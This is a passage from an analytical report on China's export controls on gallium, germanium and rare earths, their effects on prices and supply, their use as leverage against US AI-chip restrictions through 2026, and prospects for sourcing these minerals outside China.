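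After Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in October 2025, the White House announced that China would in effect remove all the controls it had imposed on these minerals since 2023. China only suspended the second clause, from 9 November 2025 until 27 November 2026. It kept the 2023 licensing system, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that it also kept the first clause, the ban on military users.

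### What happened to exports and prices

China's exports of germanium metal from January to September averaged about 4,070 kilograms a month in 2023, 2,090 in 2024 and 840 in 2025, based on totals in *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). The 2023 figure probably includes some buyers rushing to stock up before export licensing began. Russia received the largest share in 2025, at 28%.

China's exports of germanium metal did not recover after the suspension. They averaged about 600 kilograms a month in the first half of 2026, according to customs figures in 金融界's *中国上半年金属锗出口3581千克，同比减29%，6月增546%* (2026), a machine-written market brief. Monthly totals vary widely, falling from roughly 1,130 kilograms in May to 620 in June.

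Hart and Funaiole found that China's exports of unwrought gallium, the raw metal, fell further, dropping 94% in 2025, and had not recovered by May 2026. They cite AXT, a maker of gallium arsenide wafers with plants in China, which had received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States, because China treated AXT's American customers as potential military suppliers.

Gallium now sells at different prices inside and outside China. The table combines figures from S&P Global, Hart and Funaiole, and USGS's *Gallium* (2025).

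| Price per kilogram | Inside China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | $240 | about $300 |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | $420 | about $600 |
| Mid-2026 | about $300 | about $2,100 |

Gallium is not scarce in China, where producers' stocks grew by 65% in April 2026 alone, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Apr 2026* (2026). That same month, the price abroad reached what was then a record. Hart and Funaiole suggest four reasons why licences might still be so hard to get: a backlog of applications, genuine concern about military use, a wish to favour Chinese makers of gallium chips, and a wish to keep leverage over Trump. The backlog becomes a less plausible explanation each month. The other three are compatible and may all apply.

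The price of germanium metal rose from an average of $1,392 a kilogram in Europe in 2023 to about $4,100 in 2025. Unlike gallium, germanium may now be in short supply in China too. An unsigned market note from 中财网, *二氧化锗30日涨22% 锗产业链迎红外+AI新催化* (2026), reports that the price of germanium dioxide in China rose 22% in the 30 days to early November 2026, partly because of demand for fibre in AI data centres. Export controls are therefore probably not the only reason for high germanium prices.

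### How American buyers got round the ban

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in the first year of the ban, from 11,000 kilograms in 2024 to about 25,000 in 2025. China's share fell from about 38% in 2022 to below 5%. The rest came mainly from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia. All five recover gallium from the waste of chip factories, but only Japan also makes new gallium, and only a few tonnes a year.

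Some of the doubling may be the same metal counted more than once. Hart and Funaiole suspect that Neo Performance Materials, a big supplier with plants in both Canada and the United States, moves gallium back and forth across the border. American companies used only about 19,000 kilograms in 2025, and their reported stocks didn't grow, but nothing suggests that they ran short. Recycling delays the problem more than it solves it, because the scrap comes from gallium that China once sold, and Neo says that a lack of scrap is already limiting its growth.

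The ban did reduce the supply of germanium. American imports of the metal fell from 21,000 kilograms to 7,000 in 2025. Imports of germanium dioxide rose from 11,000 to 17,000, measured by germanium content, though Tolcin thinks buyers were mostly stocking up before possible tariffs on Canada. Combined imports fell by a quarter. Fibre makers, who can use the dioxide, were better off than lens makers, who need the metal.

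Some Chinese material also reached America indirectly. The clearest evidence concerns antimony, which the same order banned. BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation, reports that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Each country has only one antimony smelter, and Mexico's had reopened only that April. A Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States in six months, about 27 times as much as a year earlier.

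Levi Parker, who runs an American company called Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he got about 200 kilograms of gallium a month out of China. Agents bought it from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. At that rate, one small firm would cover an eighth of American consumption. The trade is legal under American law but illegal in China, where serious offenders can spend more than five years in prison. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month but feared that larger shipments would attract attention.

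Hart and Funaiole doubt that much gallium leaves China this way, because Chinese customs data show so little going to any country. But those data would not capture gallium declared as zinc. The price gap is better evidence for their view. At mid-2026 prices, 200 kilograms of gallium that cost $60,000 in China would sell for about $420,000 abroad. If smuggling were easy, traders would have smuggled out enough to narrow that gap.

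The sources of American imports also show why a ban on one country is hard to enforce. As long as gallium could reach the United States through Germany or Japan, China could cut off American buyers only by cutting off the intermediary countries too. Whatever its reasons, China has largely done so, and customers outside the dispute have lost supply as a result.

### The USGS model of a complete cutoff

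Two weeks before the ban, the USGS published an estimate of what a complete stop in Chinese exports would cost the American economy over a year. Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, began with the market outside China. After a cutoff, the price there rises until buyers want no more than what is left:

Q′/Q = (P′/P)^ε

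Here Q and P are the old quantity and price, Q′ and P′ are the new ones, and ε is the price elasticity of demand. The elasticity came to −0.53 for gallium and −0.245 for germanium, so buyers of both cut back only a little when prices rise. Supply also responds weakly to price, since no refinery will process more bauxite just to get the gallium.

The model then assumes that American industry's supply of the metal falls by the same percentage as everyone else's outside China, and traces the effect through tables of what 405 industries buy from one another. It finds the pattern of production that is possible with the remaining metal and closest to the old one, by minimising the squared changes in sales and value added. At first, only the part of an industry's output that contains the metal has to shrink. Finally, the model reduces the profits of the metal's users to account for its higher price.

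| Cutoff | Price outside China | Supply outside China | Loss of US GDP (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 2.6 times as high | down 39.5% | $3.1 billion ($1.7–8.2 billion) |
| Germanium | 1.26 times as high | down 5.5% | $0.4 billion ($0.01–1.1 billion) |
| Both | as above | as above | $3.4 billion ($1.7–9.0 billion) |

The loss from gallium is about 0.013% of American GDP. Makers of semiconductor devices bear 46.5% of it, and the rest falls on many industries that buy from them, including makers of circuit boards, car electronics and computers. Only 6% of the loss comes from higher prices and the rest comes from shortages, as one would expect with such cheap inputs. Germanium matters less because stocks and spare capacity elsewhere could make up for losing up to 58% of China's exports.

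The 94% fall in Chinese gallium exports comes close to the model's scenario, so its predictions can now be checked. It badly underestimated prices. Gallium outside China now costs about seven times what it did in 2023, and the price of germanium had nearly tripled by 2025, although China never stopped exporting it entirely. The model also seems to have overestimated the physical shortage, at least in the first year, since American gallium use did not fall in 2025. Buyers turned to scrap, stockpiles and smuggled metal, and paid the higher prices. The figures for 2026, when prices rose most, may be worse.

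The estimate covers only goods made in the United States. The model would miss the loss to an American data centre that had to wait for optical modules because a factory in Asia had no gallium arsenide. It treats all forms of gallium as interchangeable, though chipmakers need very pure metal that few plants can produce. It also leaves out the value of military strength. Schnebele says that gallium chips have no effective substitute in many defence uses, and according to UNU, the Pentagon held a stockpile of germanium but none of gallium.

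Even defence systems need only small amounts of gallium. Hart and Funaiole cite an estimate that one THAAD missile-defence battery needs about 77 kilograms. Parker's company was bringing in that much every 12 days.

### Whether Washington changed course

There is no sign that Washington softened or delayed a chip control because of gallium or germanium. In October 2023, less than three months after China began requiring export licences for the two metals, Washington extended its controls to more AI chips and chipmaking machines, and in December 2024 it tightened them again. Six weeks after China's ban, the Biden administration announced limits on AI-chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew those limits in May 2025, but it cited bureaucracy and harm to American innovation.

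It is less clear whether the gallium curbs won China any concessions in the truce of late 2025. China suspended its ban while Washington postponed its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, so gallium may have helped China as one part of a larger bargain. But China's rare-earth controls had done far more damage by then, and they probably account for most of what China got.

The following November was a cleaner test of whether the prospect of a renewed ban would deter Washington. The United States imposed new limits on China's access to advanced chips even though the suspension was about to expire. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out that China could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse, but it extended the suspension by two months.

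The metals failed as leverage partly because the potential loss was too small. The USGS estimated that a complete cutoff would cost a few billion dollars a year, far less than Washington thinks its lead in AI is worth. The loss so far has been much smaller. At $2,100 a kilogram, all the gallium that American companies use in a year would cost about $40 million. China also never said what would end the ban. Its order contains no demand, so even an American government that wanted to comply would have had to guess how.

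Others see the curbs as a warning and a rehearsal for restrictions on more important minerals. Stopping exports completely cost China very little, since its net gallium exports in 2022 were only about 159 tonnes, worth some $50 million at its present domestic price, and it gained a good deal of practice. China learned from licence applications which foreign companies used the metals and for what, much like the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe. The ban introduced liability for re-export, and the rerouting that followed led to a crackdown on smuggling in May 2025. China had barely used such a system against the United States in 2023, but by 2025 it was ready to apply one to rare earths. It also kept the option of using the ban again. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said in November 2026 that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

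This account is persuasive about what the curbs achieved, but it is a guess about what Beijing intended, because a government that had simply failed to sway Washington would have learned the same lessons. The curbs also gave the United States almost two years' warning that China might withhold something more painful to lose, and anyone who can open a new gallium plant will benefit from today's price outside China.

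China has since used the same method on Japan. It stopped gallium shipments there for four months in 2026, during the dispute over Taiwan, and then let them resume, Nurmamat (2026) reported in June in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*. By then China could cut off and restore the gallium supply to a single country, but Japan had not given way on Taiwan.

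## China's rare-earth controls and the American response

China's gallium ban did too little damage to change American policy. The rare-earth controls that followed in April 2025 did far more damage, and American officials gave up some of their own technology restrictions to restore supplies. No other state has gained as much from the AI leader by withholding a material. But most of the restrictions Washington gave up were only weeks or months old, and nearly all its older limits on advanced chips and chipmaking machines stayed in place.

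### Why heavy rare earths are hard to replace

The strongest permanent magnets are alloys of neodymium, iron and boron. In a motor, the coils produce a field that pushes against the magnet's own, and a magnet that cannot resist it loses part of its strength for good. This resistance, called coercivity, falls by roughly 0.6% of its room-temperature value for each degree of warming:

coercivity at T = coercivity at 20°C × (1 − 0.006 × (T − 20))

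At 150°C, which an electric car's motor can reach, a neodymium magnet keeps only about 22% of its room-temperature coercivity. Magnet makers add a few per cent of dysprosium or terbium to raise the initial coercivity, so that enough remains when the magnet is hot.

The alternatives all have drawbacks. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate more heat, but China restricted samarium at the same time as dysprosium and terbium. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are about a tenth as strong, so the motor has to be much bigger. Some motors need no permanent magnets, but a carmaker that switches to one has to redesign and retest the vehicle, which takes years.

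Refining is the main bottleneck. Neighbouring rare earths are chemically almost identical, so refineries pass a solution of them through hundreds of tanks, each of which separates them slightly more. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American exposure, puts China's share of finished magnets close to 90%, about the same as its share of refining. The United States had almost no large-scale capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

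### Licences for every destination

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The order, MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), covers metals, alloys, oxides and compounds. It also covers magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium, and sputtering targets, the discs of material that chipmakers use to deposit thin films.

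China's rare-earth order requires licences for exports to every country. American buyers had got round the earlier gallium ban by buying through Germany, Japan and other countries, and worldwide licensing closed that route. Teer (2025), a researcher on economic security, argued in May that China could hurt the United States badly only by halting or sharply reducing exports to almost every country. China was already doing this, and its worldwide magnet exports fell that month to 1,239 tonnes, 73.4% less than a year earlier, according to S&P Global.

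That fall is surprisingly large because the list did not include ordinary neodymium magnets without dysprosium or terbium. The order also required customs officers to hold any shipment whose paperwork they doubted until they resolved the doubt. Officers can't tell what a magnet contains without testing it, so they probably also held many magnets that needed no licence.

Factories soon ran short of rare earths. Ford closed its sport-utility plant in Chicago for a week in May, Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan, and aerospace manufacturers had to ration materials. Little of this affected AI companies directly. China put pressure on the United States, the AI leader, mainly through the American car and aircraft industries. A material can therefore provide leverage in a dispute about AI even if it isn't an important input to AI.

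### Geneva and London

By mid-April, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145%, and Chinese tariffs on American goods had reached 125%. In Geneva on 12 May, each side cut its rate by 115 percentage points for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April.

The Americans thought this covered rare earths. China treated the licensing as an export control that applied to everyone, and kept approving applications slowly. The two sides had agreed that China would pull back but not how far, which is the problem Schelling had described with vague demands. Beijing had its own complaint, because the day after the Geneva deal the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

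In late May Washington used chokepoints of its own. It told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which dominate chip-design software, to stop supplying China, and it suspended licences to export parts for Chinese jet engines. Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 June. That morning Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on television that he expected Washington to ease export controls immediately after a handshake, and China to release rare earths in volume.

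Washington lifted the software curb in early July. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume selling the H20 to China. Nvidia had made this AI accelerator less powerful to comply with earlier American limits.

### The October rules

The calm ended on 29 September, when the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. This affiliates rule helped set off the Nexperia dispute. On 9 October China announced new controls on five more rare earths, bringing the total to twelve, and on some industrial diamonds and battery technology.

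The most ambitious of these measures was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which claimed authority over trade between other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export:

1. magnets, sputtering targets or parts with such magnets, made outside China, if listed Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1% of the item's value;
2. listed goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making;
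3. listed goods that came from China in the first place.

The rule on re-exporting Chinese goods took effect immediately, and the other two were to follow on 1 December. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade measures, describes the rules as a Chinese counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule. The 0.1% threshold resembles the American de minimis test, but Washington normally sets its threshold at 25% for goods bound for China. Two cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium would be enough to bring a $20 fan motor under China's export controls.

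The notice also contained China's most direct threat yet to the AI supply chain. Officials would decide case by case whether to approve goods for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the machines and materials needed to make either. The same applied to goods for research on AI with possible military uses. This would have let Beijing delay supplies to TSMC, Samsung or ASML without announcing a ban.

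China was evidently responding to the rule the United States had issued ten days earlier. Under its notice, China would in principle refuse licences to blacklisted users and to subsidiaries in which they held a stake of 50% or more, the same ownership test the United States had just adopted.

It is unclear how well China could have enforced the rules. The notice required each company in a supply chain to declare to its customers how much Chinese rare earth its product contained, but China has no inspectors in Dutch or Korean factories to check. It could still refuse further supplies to any company it caught breaking the rules, which would be a serious threat to those that depend on Chinese magnets.

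### What each side suspended in South Korea

Trump responded by threatening a further 100% tariff and limits on exports of critical software from 1 November. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The table gives the main terms from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

| Subject | United States | China |
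|---|---|---|
| Export controls | suspends the affiliates rule for a year | suspends the October rare-earth controls; issues general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
| Tariffs | cuts its fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points; keeps its higher reciprocal tariffs on hold until 10 November 2026 | suspends the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since 4 March 2025 |
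| Shipping | suspends port measures against Chinese ships for a year | removes its retaliation and sanctions |
| Companies | no commitment | ends its investigations of American chip firms; lets Nexperia's Chinese plants export again |
| Farm goods and drugs | no commitment | buys 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year until 2028; restricts chemicals used to make fentanyl |

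Beijing's own orders were narrower than the commitments in this table, which comes from one of the parties and makes China appear to give more than the United States. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" on Rare-Earth Export Controls*, China suspended six of its October notices on 7 November and its gallium ban two days later. Pillsbury, another law firm, pointed out that China made no announcement about the April licensing system. That system, which had stopped the car plants, therefore stayed in force.

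### What Washington got for its concessions

China's magnet exports recovered to 5,238 tonnes in March 2026, more than the about 4,660 tonnes that S&P Global's percentages imply for May 2024. Shipments to the United States recovered less well. They fell steadily from October 2025 to March 2026 and were still below their 2024 average after an increase in April, according to a May update by Silverado (2026), a Washington policy group.

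The supply of rare-earth metals and compounds barely recovered. An earlier analysis by Silverado (2026) found that China sent the United States 56 tonnes between May 2025 and February 2026, down 93% from 792 tonnes in the same months a year before. Almost four of those ten months came after the truce. Some aerospace suppliers temporarily stopped production because they lacked yttrium, which helps protect turbine blades from heat. Exports picked up in March but were back to zero by May, according to Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026).

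China never suspended its ban on sales to American military users, which may be part of the explanation. American purchases had been mostly yttrium and lutetium, and many yttrium buyers supply both civilian and military aircraft makers. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, sees a broader strategy. In its view, China raised exports of most materials again in late 2025 but kept them low and tightly controlled because a complete cutoff would have set off an all-out search for other suppliers.

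Washington has since lowered its expectations. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced only that China would "address" American concerns about shortages. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* notes that the earlier promise to "effectively eliminate" the controls had disappeared, and interprets this as implicitly accepting the licensing system. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* describes the longer-term American response, which uses loans, guaranteed purchases and price floors to create new supply.

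### Which technology concessions the minerals bought

Arcesati argues in *Avoiding a race to the bottom* that in 2025 China's mineral controls forced Washington to soften restrictions on design software, jet engines and some AI chips. That seems right for the software but is much less certain for the chips.

One way to keep the cases apart is to ask how likely each concession would have been anyway. If its chance was P₀ without the mineral controls and P₁ with them, then the chance that the controls made the difference, given that Washington did concede, is

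(P₁ − P₀) ÷ P₁

Suppose Washington had a 40% chance of allowing some sale without pressure from China and an 80% chance with it. If Washington allowed a sale under that pressure, there would be a 50% chance that the minerals were the reason. Nobody can measure these chances, so the last column of the table contains only rough estimates.

| American restriction | Introduced | Eased | Chance that minerals made the difference |
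|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | 90% |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | 80% |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | April 2025 | July 2025 | 50% |
| Limits covering Nvidia's H200 | October 2022 | December 2025 to January 2026 | 15–20% |

The evidence is strongest for design software. Washington imposed the ban while it was complaining about slow rare-earth licences, Hassett publicly described the exchange before the talks, and the ban ended three weeks after them. Synopsys and Cadence, which got about 16% and 12% of their revenue from China, surely lobbied too, but companies rarely get a national-security order reversed within six weeks. Washington also gave up little, because Chinese designers had been able to buy the software until late May and the ban was a bargaining chip it had only just created.

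**The affiliates rule.** Both governments put this exchange in writing. The rule had a real security purpose, which was to stop blacklisted companies from buying American technology through subsidiaries, but it was in force for only about six weeks, from 29 September to 10 November (DLA Piper, *US trade deal with China update*, 2025). China's ban on exports from Nexperia's plants was also threatening carmakers at the time, and Trump wanted soybean sales and action on fentanyl. But the rare-earth rules were the largest new threat in the negotiations, and Washington probably would not have suspended the affiliates rule so quickly without them.

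American officials have contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about whether the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in exchange for rare earths. In June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that there was no trade of chips for rare earths. A month later he said that the United States had used the H20 as a negotiating chip in Geneva and London, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that the administration had put it in the deal with the magnets. These apparent admissions may be unreliable, because both men were defending an unpopular sale that was easier to justify as a trade for magnets than as a favour to Nvidia.

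Nvidia also had a strong case for the reversal. The licence requirement had forced it to write off $4.5 billion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump a few days before the decision. Huang and some White House advisers argued that without the H20, Chinese developers would build their software around Huawei's chips. The government later arranged to take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Within weeks of the reversal, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, which suggests that China hadn't bargained hard for it. Beijing reportedly cared more about high-bandwidth memory, but Washington didn't relax its controls on that memory.

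Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the **H200**, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds. This is the only concession in the table that went beyond the rules he had inherited, and it has the weakest link to minerals. The Busan terms do not mention it, and China had already suspended its October controls. Trump has his own reasons to favour such sales. In November 2026, after Huang had resigned, Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring him back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that this was a "huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports to China. Minerals may still have mattered indirectly by making Trump value good relations with Xi more.

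Washington introduced three of the four restrictions after China's April controls and withdrew each of them within about three months, but it kept its bans on EUV machines and Nvidia's newest chips throughout. The condition for giving in to a threat, C < q × L, predicts roughly this pattern. Washington loses little by postponing a new rule on subsidiaries (a low C), while idle car plants are expensive (a high L). The controls that Washington regards as the basis of its lead in AI have a far higher C, and China's pressure did not come close to getting them lifted.

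### The tariff concessions

It is harder to credit the mineral controls with the tariff cuts. Before the Geneva talks, a 145% tariff had nearly stopped a large part of American trade with China, and retailers were warning of empty shelves. Investors had already forced Trump to suspend his higher tariffs on most other countries for 90 days on 9 April, after a sharp fall in the bond market, though those countries had withheld no exports. He would probably have cut the Chinese rate before long without the mineral controls, though perhaps by less.

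At Busan, Trump cut the tariff he had imposed over fentanyl by another 10 percentage points, and China promised action on fentanyl in return. The October controls may have hastened that trade, but it also made sense without them. The benefit to China was brief, because the Supreme Court struck down the legal basis of both the fentanyl and the reciprocal tariffs less than four months later. Beijing had therefore used some of its leverage to remove tariffs that the ruling would soon have ended anyway.

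*From Industrial Policy to Coercion* credits China's rare-earth controls with lowering tariffs, halting new technology restrictions and rolling back some existing ones. The claimed halt deserves the most attention because it describes deterrence rather than compellence. The events of November 2026 make it possible to test that claim.

### The chip curbs of November 2026

The truce was due to expire in November 2026, but the two governments agreed in September to extend it (Rao, *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions*, 2026). On 9 November, China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended its suspension of the affiliates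 rule to the same date (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

A week later, on 16 November, the department issued new limits on China's use of American AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which the old rules on physical shipments did not prevent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes:

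- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the user is an American company.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for certain foreign designers is harmless.

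"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758

A data centre, or a group of linked ones, can therefore rent out the equivalent of about 760 H100s to Chinese companies before the rule applies. That is enough for a modest business but far too little to train a leading model.

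Strict enforcement would threaten a large share of China's advanced computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third of that power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

Beijing objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

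But on 24 November China extended the suspension of its gallium ban to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Letting the suspension lapse would have been the easiest way to retaliate. Soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, the largest from a Chinese airline since 2017.

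### Did the threat fail?

China's rare-earth leverage appears not to have deterred the United States. The threat was at its most credible, because the United States had felt the effects of China's controls only a year before. Washington still adopted its broadest chip restrictions since Trump returned to office, on the day he left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi. It can't have overlooked the risk, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (BIS, 2026), and Treasury Secretary Bessent had negotiated the truce.

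Doing nothing had become riskier for the administration. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access, and senators were preparing tougher ones. If the administration had not acted, Congress might have written the rules itself.

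Washington may also have come to doubt that China would retaliate. If, hypothetically, it valued the new rule at $30 billion and expected a renewed cutoff to cost $100 billion, then under the condition C < q × L it would hold back only if it put the chance of a cutoff (q) above 30%. Its estimate of q had probably been falling. Teer found in 2025 that for three years China had answered every American tightening with new economic weapons, but that pattern broke in 2026. When Washington moved in June to close loopholes in its chip rules, China responded with a statement (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). It protested again in October, when Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (People's Daily, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

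### A threat in reserve

Chinese experts close to the government say the response has only been postponed. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a commerce ministry institute, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and still had "many options". He said the response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. He told the Global Times that the gallium extension was a sign of goodwill.

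The calendar gives this account some support. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January | suspensions of China's October controls and the American affiliates rule end |
| 19 January | public comments on the chip rule close |
| 27 January | suspension of China's gallium ban ends |
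| 17 February | existing data centres must have licences |

China could therefore renew its own suspensions for a month or two at a time while it waits to see whether Washington softens the rule. Retaliating in November would have used up its threat before the rule had done much damage.

Xi also has reasons unrelated to chips to avoid a confrontation. He wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027, at which he expects a fourth term, and he is still purging senior officials. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. These motives would make Beijing patient even if it never intended to use its rare-earth controls, so its patience is not good evidence that it will retaliate.

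Washington's ability to retaliate probably matters as much as any of this. If China restored its October controls, Washington could bring back the affiliates rule, ban design software again, raise tariffs under other laws and end the H200 sales. China has more to lose than when it first restricted rare earths, because the truce has since given it access to some chips that it could not buy before.

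### What Washington left out

The mineral threat may also have delayed and weakened the new rule. Trump provided the best evidence of delay. Asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, he suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives and had some interest in excusing him. But fear of Chinese retaliation was clearly a normal consideration in his administration.

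The contents of the rule support the same interpretation, though not conclusively. It did not ban direct sales of the H200 to China or revive the affiliates rule. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt, which should help some of China's largest internet firms. But the exemption for American companies abroad more likely reflects domestic lobbying, and Trump's liking for chip exports could explain why the rule did not ban H200 sales.

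The strongest sign of restraint is the long gap before the rule. The Biden administration issued four major rounds of chip controls, the last in January 2025. The Trump administration issued nothing comparable for almost 22 months, although Congress was demanding action and Chinese companies were openly renting the chips they couldn't buy. Trump's views explain part of that gap. But he approved the affiliates rule in September 2025, before China had shown how it could retaliate, and he has not brought it back.

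The evidence suggests that China's leverage over minerals delayed and narrowed American chip controls, but could not stop a measure once the political pressure for it became strong enough. This is still more influence over an AI leader than the Netherlands or Taiwan has achieved. It depends on Washington believing that Beijing would restrict mineral exports again, and that belief weakens each time Beijing does not respond to a new American restriction.

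If the data centres lose their Chinese customers in February and China extends its suspensions again, it will be hard to keep describing the threat as merely held in reserve. The MATCH Act could bring an earlier test, since China has threatened to respond if it becomes law.

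## How far rare earths, gallium and germanium can be sourced outside China

China's threat to restrict mineral exports also weakens as other countries build mines, refineries and magnet plants. On current plans, they could replace China's gallium exports by about 2028. Replacing its magnets and heavy rare earths will take much longer, probably until the mid-2030s or later.

### From mine to magnet

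Magnets account for about 95% of the value of rare earths used worldwide, and the main magnet elements are neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium. In *Rare Earth Elements*, the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) puts demand for these four elements outside China at about 40,000 tonnes a year and expects it to grow by half by 2035. The table shows how much of that demand suppliers outside China and Myanmar could meet. It excludes Myanmar because China relies on Myanmar's heavy rare earths.

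| Stage | Now | 2035, existing plants and their expansions | 2035, with all announced new plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 45% | 50% | about 85% |
| Separation | 20% | 25% | 55–65% |
| Metal and magnets | 14% | under 20% | about 30% |

The last column divides the announced tonnages by a demand of 60,000 tonnes. Separation has a range because the IEA's main report gives just under 40,000 tonnes, while its *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* puts planned refining at two-thirds of mine output. *China Strikes Back at the Pentagon's Rare Earth Bet* (Khalid, 2026) presents the middle column as everything that exists or is planned, which makes the outlook seem worse than it is. But the last column is too optimistic, because some announced plants will open late or never.

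A supply chain that avoids China can make no more magnets than its narrowest stage allows. With every announced plant running in 2035, that is

min(50,000, 35,000, 18,000) = 18,000 tonnes of rare earths

or 30% of demand. Much of the extra ore would still have to go to China for processing.

**Mining** is the easiest stage. The United States mined almost 13% of the world's rare earths in 2025, and Lynas, the Australian company that Japan rescued, mined about 7%. The IEA expects Lynas's Mount Weld mine to add 21,300 tonnes a year by 2035 and MP Materials' Mountain Pass mine in California to add 11,000, counting all rare earths. A new mine at Nolans in Australia would add 17,000. New projects take about eight years on average, so most of the mines that will matter in 2035 are already planned. Heavy rare earths are in short supply, though. China mines 84% of the world's dysprosium and Myanmar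 another 9%, according to *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon* (Teer, 2026).

**Separation** is harder, especially for the heavy elements, which can need up to 40 times as many processing stages as the light ones. When China imposed its controls in April 2025, nobody else separated heavy rare earths on a commercial scale. Lynas has since started producing dysprosium and terbium. It planned to add samarium in April 2026 and four more heavy elements, including yttrium, by mid-2027. MP Materials was aiming for large-scale heavy separation by mid-2026. The Japanese and French governments are putting €216 million into Caremag, a plant in France with no published start date. It is meant to produce 15% of the world's dysprosium and terbium. If buyers outside China use about 40% of those two elements, as they do of magnet rare earths in general, Caremag could meet more than a third of their needs.

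Some of the other plans look shaky. Lynas also plans to build a refinery in Texas, but the IEA places it at Long Mott, Teer places it at Corpus Christi, and *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* places it at Hondo.

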